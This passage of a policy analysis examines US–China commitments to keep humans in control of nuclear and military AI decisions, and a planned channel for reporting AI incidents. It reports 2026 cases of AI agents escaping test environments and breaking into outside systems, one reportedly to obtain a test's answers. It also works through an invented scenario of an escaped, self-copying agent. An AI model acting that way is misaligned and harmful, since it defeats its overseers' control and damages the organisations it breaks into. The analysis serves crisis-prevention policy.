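The United States had already made a wider promise with France and the United Kingdom in July 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), submitted to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three states promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy. They also promised to keep procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, and to be open about their nuclear doctrine and budgets. The Lima statement has no equivalent of either of these further promises.

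Chinese officials were using similar language about weapons in general. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco to hold talks on AI. Later that month a reporter asked China's defence ministry about rumours of a deal with Washington on military AI. The ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, answered that weapon systems should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

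American and Chinese officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement, although both governments later called the dialogue "candid and constructive".

In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a non-binding "blueprint for action" whose wording on nuclear weapons was close to that of 2022. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it and that China did not. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear launch decisions. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan replied that he could not speak for the Chinese.

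The Lima wording was narrower than the Seoul wording, which may have been enough for China to accept it. Xi may also have preferred a statement made with the American president alone to one drafted at a summit in the capital of an American ally, much as the Soviet navy valued dealing directly with the Americans in 1972. China has not publicly explained its reasons.

### Where AI can enter nuclear command

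The decision whether to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a longer process. Sensors detect something, staff work out what it is, planners prepare options, the leader chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. Software has long done some of this work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting images or language. Under this broad definition, AI could have a part in every step.

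Early-warning satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track whatever is in flight. AI could help tell a missile from something harmless. The Soviet system failed at this in September 1983, when it apparently mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. An AI system might do better, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on tests and simulations.

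Data fusion software can merge satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements into a single picture or score. The KGB's VRYAN model, which turned 40,000 elements into one number, was an early attempt. The danger is that merging can hide how much independent evidence supports the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a satellite system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then a hundred times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

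Adding a radar system with the same error rate helps if the two systems make their mistakes independently. Both will then give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and a double alarm has about a 99 per cent chance of being real. But if one AI model interprets the data from both systems and makes the same mistake each time, the officer on duty still sees two alarms, but the second adds no information and the chance that they are real is still about 1 per cent.

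In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could check a warning of five missiles against ground radars, which showed none. He also thought five were far too few for a real first strike.

In nuclear planning, AI could match weapons to targets, estimate casualties and rank the options for a leader. A leader with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from that list, so leaving an option off may rule it out before the leader sees the list.

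In communications, AI could route orders around damaged links or detect intruders on the network. A mistake might delay a genuine order or let a false one through.

A machine could itself order a launch whenever its inputs met certain conditions. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system intended to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few duty officers in a bunker still had to send the final order. They would have known little about what was happening outside, so it is debatable whether they would have been in control.

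The Lima sentence clearly applies only to the launch decision. An American or Chinese AI system could identify an attack, assess it, and draft and recommend a response within seconds, and both governments would still be keeping their word as long as a person made the choice. The 2022 promise also covers steps before and after that decision. "Informing" includes warning, data fusion and planning, and "executing" includes communications. But the promise doesn't ban AI from any of these steps, and each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

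### Why the sentence was easy to accept

Neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide on nuclear use, so neither gave up a capability it was publicly seeking. Neither had to open a site to inspectors, publish a procedure or dismantle anything. The cost c in the acceptance condition set out earlier was therefore close to zero. The harm m from making a rival's unwelcome activity safer was also close to zero, because human control of nuclear missiles doesn't help China or the United States do anything the other dislikes.

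Because the statement required so little, a government could accept it even if it thought the danger was tiny. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the long term, two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He was thus defending the statement mostly for its side benefits, which are b in the condition.

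The presidents also did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is or who was making it dangerous. Their officials had disagreed about that in Geneva six months earlier, when the Americans worried about Chinese misuse and the Chinese worried about American attempts to hold China back. Both views are compatible with keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons.

However, because the promise required so little of the governments that made it, it revealed little about them. A government secretly planning to automate its launch decisions could have made the same promise as readily as one appalled by the idea.

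The commitment to human control might also become harder to keep. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a surprise attack on its leaders, and a government with the same fear today might come to want an automatic response. It would then have to forgo that response to keep its word, and its rival would have more reason to doubt that it had done so.

### The case against the statement and the case for it

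No outsider can verify that a government is keeping the Lima commitment. Satellites can count missile silos, and sailors could see most breaches of the 1972 naval agreement, but a launch centre where officers decide looks the same from outside as one where they approve whatever the computer recommends. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and they could not be sure that the same version would run in a crisis. Both governments would also have good reason to refuse inspection. The superpowers were unwilling to give up much cruder secrets in 1958, and anyone who learned from the code how a warning system recognises an attack could also learn how to deceive it.

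A more basic complaint is that the statement still allows AI to influence the decision through advice. People under time pressure often accept a machine's recommendation even when they have grounds to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If the system reports an attack with high confidence and ranks retaliation as the best option, a president who approves the strike in four minutes has formally kept human control but may have contributed very little to the decision.

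Chinese officials have made a similar complaint about the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", among other practices, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He did not say how much influence would be excessive, and the Lima statement does not require either country to limit that influence.

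Sullivan had answered much of this criticism in advance. He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that a simple proposition about human control was a good place to start. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, not arms control. On this view, the statement should not be judged by whether it can be verified, because its aim was to establish a principle and build on it.

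The statement may well have some effect as a norm. An American or Chinese official who opposes automating part of the launch process can now cite their own president. A later president who wanted to reverse the policy openly would have to explain why. Both effects would be hard to see from outside, and a government that changed its policy in secret would avoid having to explain the change.

The hope of further talks has less support. Sullivan declined to predict further steps and said he had "no assurances of any kind" from Trump's incoming team. In the following two years, the United States and China announced no negotiations to turn the 2024 statement into rules. Early in 2026 both declined to join the declaration of another military AI summit, in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports. The head of the Chinese delegation,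 Li Chijiang, did speak there in favour of "human-centered" military AI.

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

In Washington in September 2026, Xi urged Trump, Biden's successor, to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At that summit they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

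They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, he described the agreement in three ways, using "SI" for super intelligence:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
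- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These descriptions differ in scope. An agreement that humans must be involved in any military decision would cover a drone that picks out a single vehicle, but one limited to major operations probably would not. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and he did not mention nuclear weapons or the Lima statement.

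Trump was vaguer. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both saw a need for at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Chinese account contains no agreement on military AI. Xinhua reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributed this view to Xi alone, whereas the Chinese texts on Lima attributed the nuclear sentence to both presidents. Xinhua did report one agreement from Shenzhen, to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but did not connect it with AI. It used the new term "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

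Bessent may have been describing a document, since he spoke of what happens "when it says that both sides agree". If there is one, neither government appears to have published it by early December 2026, and no Chinese official appears to have confirmed his description. The foreign ministry published its fuller version of the Lima statement within a day of that meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

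The accounts don't contradict each other. Trump and Xi could have agreed in conversation on a general idea, which Bessent then stated more precisely. Beijing should have no objection to the substance, since its defence ministry had called for human control of weapon systems since 2023. But until China confirms the Shenzhen agreement, it rests on an American official's report of a conversation, which is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the matching sentences from Lima.

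In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead in AI because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement with Xi. American and Chinese officials therefore still describe the danger differently, with Washington pointing to Chinese models and Beijing to the American military's use of AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a text if they have one.

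### Comparing the commitments and looking for evidence

| Step or activity | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and data fusion | Human control and involvement, where "critical to informing" the decision | Not covered | Unclear |
| Planning | Same | Not covered | Human involvement, on the widest reading |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | Human control | Human involvement, since this is plainly a major military action |
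| Sending the order | Human control and involvement, where "critical to executing" the decision | Not covered | Unclear |
| Non-nuclear operations | Not covered | Only a general call for prudence | Human involvement, at least in major operations |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement but requires a weaker human role. Controlling a decision includes being able to stop it, but a person could be "involved" merely by approving the general plan days earlier or watching a screen while the system chooses targets. The weaker word may have made the wider scope acceptable. The US military reportedly already uses AI widely in its operations, so requiring real human control of every military decision would have constrained it much more than the Lima statement did.

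Evidence about the Lima commitment would mostly be written. A government could publish the orders that specify who must approve a launch, describe how it trains crews to question a computer's assessment, or explain after a false alarm what the officers on duty knew and how long they had. It could also invite the other side's officers to watch an exercise in which a crew must reject a false warning. None of this would prove what the software does in wartime, but it would be harder to fake over many years than a one-sentence commitment. There would also be more evidence about the United States than about China, because the United States publishes much more about its nuclear forces.

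A secret breach would most likely be revealed by a spy or a defector, just as Oleg Gordievsky revealed the KGB's search for signs of a Western attack. The other government might then know about the breach but be unable to show its evidence.

There should be more evidence about compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, because armies conduct ordinary operations far more often than anyone considers using nuclear weapons. Journalists, legislators and investigators can sometimes establish who approved a strike, what the AI recommended and how long the officer took to review it. But without agreed definitions, they could not say whether the officer had complied. If he approved five hundred AI-selected targets in an hour, Washington could argue that he had complied because a human was involved, while Beijing could argue that he had not been in control.

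## The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed this the next day. By early December neither government had published a definition of such an incident or announced that the channel was working.

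### One agreement under two names

The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version in English. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
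| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Xinhua's short *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments and no further detail. Neither government explained what it thought might go wrong. In the 1987 agreement on risk reduction centres, Washington and Moscow had at least named misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident.

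Trump introduced "super intelligence" as a name for AI after complaining on social media about the usual term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on the new name, but the Chinese text still uses the old one.

The difference in names is harmless as long as officials on both sides mean the same thing. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that an ordinary chatbot or coding tool was not "SI". The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had a similar loophole, because it required reports only of events that could create a risk of nuclear war.

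### Trump, Xi and the dispute over chips

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the September visit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he went further and said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI, BigGo Finance reported.

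The two governments also disagree about international rules. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September 2026 and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

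Neither president's public remarks are a full threat assessment, and officials below them may see things differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the AI talks, counted runaway agents among the main risks when he described the planned channel on 21 September, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes. Bessent seems to have taken fairly seriously at least one of the fears that Trump dismisses.

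The dispute over chips concerns each country's intentions towards the other. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. Washington regards these limits as a precaution, while Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its industry.

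In May 2026, when the two governments were planning a "protocol" on AI safety during a summit in Beijing, Bessent said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to give the same reason, and might join the talks partly to learn about models more advanced than China's own.

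The two governments reached the September agreement without settling any of this. The agreement does not commit either side to slow its AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. The superpowers got their hotline in 1963 by separating it from disarmament. The US and Chinese negotiators likewise kept their channel separate from the chip dispute and the argument over regulation, so neither government had to give up much to accept it.

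### The dialogue due in November

To prepare for the September summit, economic officials met in New York the weekend before and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The AI talks were part of consultations on trade, and the Chinese side called them candid and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). People involved on the Chinese side said the two countries had left the specific questions for November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

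On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries and said that their interests would not always coincide.

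Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But on 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering there began, the two governments had still not announced a date for a session of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month.

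As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. Officials may have met privately, or the White House may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since Trump said that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence. The Shenzhen meeting produced the understanding on humans in military decisions that Bessent described, but no announced decision about the incident channel. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, suggested a possible reason in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI, and that both governments might want to start with something that could show results.

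### What the public texts leave open

The most important gap is the lack of a clear trigger for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the day after the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Bessent narrowed the question slightly in November, when he spoke of a government reporting incidents involving its own models. If the channel is limited to such reports, a government that suffers an intrusion and doesn't know whose model is responsible might not be able to use it.

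It's also unclear which models are a government's "own". Several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, modify and run. If a criminal in a third country used one of them to attack an American hospital, Beijing and Washington could reasonably disagree about whether it was China's incident.

The public texts do not name an office in either capital to staff the channel. The officials who negotiated it work on trade and finance and are unlikely to have engineers on duty overnight. The public texts also do not require either government to acknowledge or answer a message. China refused a call from the American defence secretary in 2023, so Washington has reason to want such a requirement.

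Confidentiality is another open question. An American AI company may want to tell its customers about an accident before Washington has told Beijing, or may want nobody to know. The two governments also have not published a plan for what follows a notice, such as a joint technical inquiry or a yearly review.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, or "red telephone". The hotline's founding memorandum also left out most of these points, and the link still worked in June 1967. But its users were two leaders who could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency. An AI incident will normally begin with engineers who have no contact with national leaders, and they need to know what to report and to whom.

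### Proposals since 2021

In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *AI and International Stability* by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. They focused mainly on armed forces and proposed, among other measures, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 naval agreement. When an uncrewed boat cuts across a warship's path, the warship's captain cannot tell whether somebody ordered the manoeuvre, the software chose it or something broke. Agreed rules for how such machines behave, and a way to ask about them, would reduce this uncertainty. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a commitment to human control of nuclear launch decisions, which Biden and Xi affirmed almost four years later.

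In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The participants identified six kinds:

- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- published descriptions of models and their limits;
- marks that show where a piece of content came from;
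- joint attempts to break models, and joint crisis exercises;
- sharing datasets and tests.

The September 2026 agreement contains a version of the first two, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described resembles the last. The workshop also brought private developers into a field that had involved almost only governments.

Proposals became more specific once the channel was on the agenda. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments needed "a habit of talking". They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology on the last day of the Washington summit, before the White House had released its text. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project for a communications system resilient enough to use in a crisis. Resilience matters particularly for AI incidents because an agent loose on the internet might disrupt the network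 that officials need to discuss it.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War crisis contacts as an example. He argued that the United States and China still had no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice, or common understanding of how to respond, so either country could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details. EconoTimes summarises both arguments.

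Yuyuan Tantian's commentary set out the fullest Chinese agenda. Under this agenda, the two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say, since the consequences could affect all of them.

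This agenda raises the central question of whether rivals need a shared threat assessment. According to the commentary, coordination is impossible if the two sides define "major risk" differently. The launch notices of 1988 suggest otherwise, since they worked without defining a dangerous test. LaRoche's shared criteria could be equally mechanical, so his argument doesn't require the two governments to rank the dangers of AI together. If they started by ranking them, they might fail to agree, as the experts in Geneva did in 1958.

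Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the next step should instead be to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared safety duties might prevent some incidents, but they would also take the dialogue into regulation, where Trump is least willing to move. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that his state could try things out first.

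### From launch notices to AI notices

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Launch notices, 1987–88 | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A leader decides to write; "emergency" has no definition | Close encounters and breaches of the rules | Every planned long-range missile launch, at least 24 hours ahead | Events that engineers can establish quickly without judging how dangerous they are |
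| Operator | Staff at terminals in the Pentagon and Moscow | Crews on the spot, then naval attachés | A permanently staffed centre in each capital | A permanently staffed office that can reach developers and network defenders at any hour |
| Content | Whatever the leader writes | Code signals; reports of particular manoeuvres | Dates, launch area and impact area | How to recognise the system, how to stop it, and when the next message will come |
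| Reply | No duty | No deadline; navies can raise complaints at the review | None needed | Quick acknowledgement, and a duty to check when the other side asks about a system |
| Review | None in the memorandum | Yearly and private, between the navies | At least yearly, between the centres | Private, with engineers present, after each incident and at least once a year |

A workable rule might require a notice when an AI system has entered someone else's computers without permission, or when its developer can no longer account for every running copy. The rule would apply if the system might have reached the other country. An engineer could often establish these facts within hours, and an official who thinks AI is a minor hazard could apply the rule as easily as one who fears it threatens humanity. Some notices would concern trivial events, but handling them would keep the staff in practice.

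The two governments could also notify each other of planned events. If a company was about to test an agent's hacking skills on a system connected to the internet, its government could send the other the dates and network addresses. Defenders in the other country could then compare any strange traffic with the notice. This is the closest AI equivalent of a launch notice. Companies would dislike it because rivals would learn when and where to watch.

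### An agent gets loose

In July 2026 two American companies reported incidents of this kind. OpenAI said that an agent had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and broken into the systems of three organisations. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, describes both reports. OpenAI has also said that in June, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

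In this invented case, a developer in California is testing an agent that finds and exploits flaws in software. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, uses it to get onto the internet and starts copying itself to outside servers. The number of copies doubles every three hours.

| Hours since escape | Running copies | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The agent installs a copy of itself on a rented server in Singapore. | |
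| 6 | 4 | A monitoring program flags odd traffic. An engineer stops the test and believes that is the end of it. | One copy enters the network of a port operator. |
| 9 | 8 | The logs show that the agent got out. The engineers find six copies and suspect there are more. | The port's security staff notice an intruder. |
| 12 | 16 | Executives and lawyers discuss whom to tell. | The port reports the intrusion. Investigators trace it to Singapore and then to an American AI company. |
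| 15 | 32 | The developer telephones the federal government. | Officials ask whether American intelligence is behind it. |
| 18 | 64 | The duty office in Washington sends a notice to Beijing. | The duty office in Beijing acknowledges it. |

A Chinese official who sees only the right-hand column has good reason to suspect an attack. Software from an American company is inside a Chinese port, and the American government has been silent. If he already believes that Washington wants to hold China back, the intrusion will confirm it for him. He might recommend retaliating against an American port before anyone in Washington knows there is a problem.

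The first notice could be short. Washington would tell Beijing that an AI agent from the United States had been running outside its developer's control for eighteen hours, that the American government had not directed it, and that some copies might be in China. The notice would list the network addresses the agent was using, the "fingerprints" of its files (short codes that let a defender search for exact copies), any known way of stopping the agent, and the time of the next message. Washington could leave the company's name, the purpose of the test and the flaw that let the agent out for later messages.

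Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this message, since an attacker might send the same one as cover. Chinese defenders could test it by blocking the addresses and seeing whether the copies stopped, much as a radar operator can check a missile against a launch notice. If they did, Washington would have helped to end the supposed attack, which is better evidence than a denial. It isn't proof, because an attacker could reveal sixty copies and hide four. The defenders shouldn't install any repair software that Washington sends, which could itself contain an attack. Lists of addresses and fingerprints are safer because a defender can use them without running anyone else's program.

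If Beijing replied with the locations of the copies it had found, the American engineers could also improve their count. But Chinese officials might not want to reveal which of their networks were vulnerable, and might answer only that they had received the message and were acting on it. Even then, Washington would know that somebody in Beijing had the explanation.

The server in Singapore is outside the bilateral channel, so Singapore's government would need its own warning. The company renting out the server could probably shut down the copy faster than any government. This supports Yuyuan Tantian's case for involving other countries, but if the US and China waited for a worldwide system, they would have nothing to use in the meantime.

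### Where the precedent fails

During the Cold War, the government sending a launch notice controlled the missile. In the invented case, private employees knew what had happened nine hours before the duty office sent its notice. They had reasons to wait, because they wanted to understand the problem and feared lawsuits and bad publicity. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers up to fifteen days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow for this channel. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of important networks as little as an hour to report a serious cyber incident. A Chinese port might therefore alert its government well before the responsible American company alerted Washington.

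Each government can fix much of this at home without the other's agreement. It can require its developers to keep a contact on duty and to report incidents by telephone within hours, and it can promise that an early report will not count as an admission of fault. These measures help least with models that people download and run themselves, because the original developer may have no logs and no way to shut the models off.

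A second difficulty is that nobody may notice an AI incident, or know whose system caused it. When an American warship scraped along a Soviet one in 1967, each crew knew the other was there. But Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken into some of its internal datasets before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* recounts. OpenAI said the models were trying to obtain the solutions to a test of their hacking skills. Before OpenAI's announcement, an outsider could have suspected a criminal or a hostile state. Such a delay is awkward between companies in friendly countries, but it could be dangerous if an American developer's models broke into a Chinese port's systems.

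The best option for the channel is to borrow the laser rule from the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which required a crew to check when asked but not to explain itself. A government that found an unknown agent in its networks would send its fingerprints to the other government and ask whether the agent came from there. The other government would have to ask its country's developers and stop the agent if it could.

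This works for accidents. If the agent belongs to an intelligence service, the government will probably deny it or say that it doesn't know, as Russia denied interfering in the 2016 American election. A channel can't expose that kind of lie, but it can still help the many officials who really don't know what a company in their own country has released.

A notice may also reveal valuable information. If the agent spread through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full explanation would reveal the flaw to a rival's hackers before anyone had fixed it. It could also show how capable the newest model was. Governments and companies therefore have reason to be selective, and those left out resent it. In SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh complains that Anthropic, whose Mythos model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, did not share the information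 with any banks outside the United States. He was speaking about banks in allied countries, and China could expect to be told less than they were.

An AI notice could identify the agent and leave out the flaw it exploited, just as a submarine's launch notice left out its exact position. That would fit Chan's advice to begin with information that isn't sensitive. But this is only a partial solution, because if defenders remove the copies and can't fix the flaw that let them in, new copies may arrive the same day. The sender must then choose between keeping the flaw secret and stopping the damage, and a government might well choose secrecy.

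Speed is harder to deal with. In the hypothetical case, there were 64 copies when the first notice went out, and there would have been 1,024 if officials had spent another twelve hours improving the wording. Governments have wasted similar amounts of time before, as the Politburo did with one of its hotline messages in June 1967.

Officials can save time by fixing the form of the first notice in advance and giving the duty officer standing permission to send it without a minister's approval. Technical teams can exchange addresses directly, without waiting for diplomats. Some incidents will still be over in minutes, before anyone has read the first alarm. A notice sent afterward can't limit the damage, but it can explain what happened, as Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* did, and that explanation could stop a government from retaliating for an accident.

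Finally, one side may think the danger is negligible and see no safety reason for a channel. Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. But the channel does not require either side to believe a catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still accept that an AI agent might break into a foreign port's computer systems, since agents broke into those of several organisations in the summer of 2026.

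Suppose a government sees no chance of catastrophe, but sees a 10 per cent chance each year that its rival will mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack. It values the loss from such a mistake at 50 in arbitrary units, and expects the channel to cut the risk by a fifth. The channel is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1 a year to that government, which should accept if its share of the staff and equipment costs 0.3 a year. A rival that feared much worse outcomes would value the same channel more, and the two would not need to compare their reasons.

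Each government could also expect side benefits. The United States, which worries about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, might learn more about those models. China might get early warning of accidents involving American models more advanced than its own. But a Chinese official could object that the channel would make American companies bolder. Beijing makes the same objection to safety rules for American patrols. It is weaker for the AI channel because American companies were already testing these agents before any channel existed, and China's own companies are building agents too.

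Signing an agreement to create the channel is easier to justify than keeping it staffed. A president who thinks the danger is small may gladly announce a channel at a summit but be less willing to pay for translators and engineers on every night shift, or to make companies report to them. China has repeatedly suspended talks over Taiwan, and a channel that grew out of trade negotiations could also become leverage in a dispute over tariffs or chips. Regular use would give both governments more reason to keep it going. A few routine notices a week about planned tests and minor AI escapes would also show whether anyone was answering, well before either side had to explain a serious incident such as its software getting into the computer systems of the other's port.
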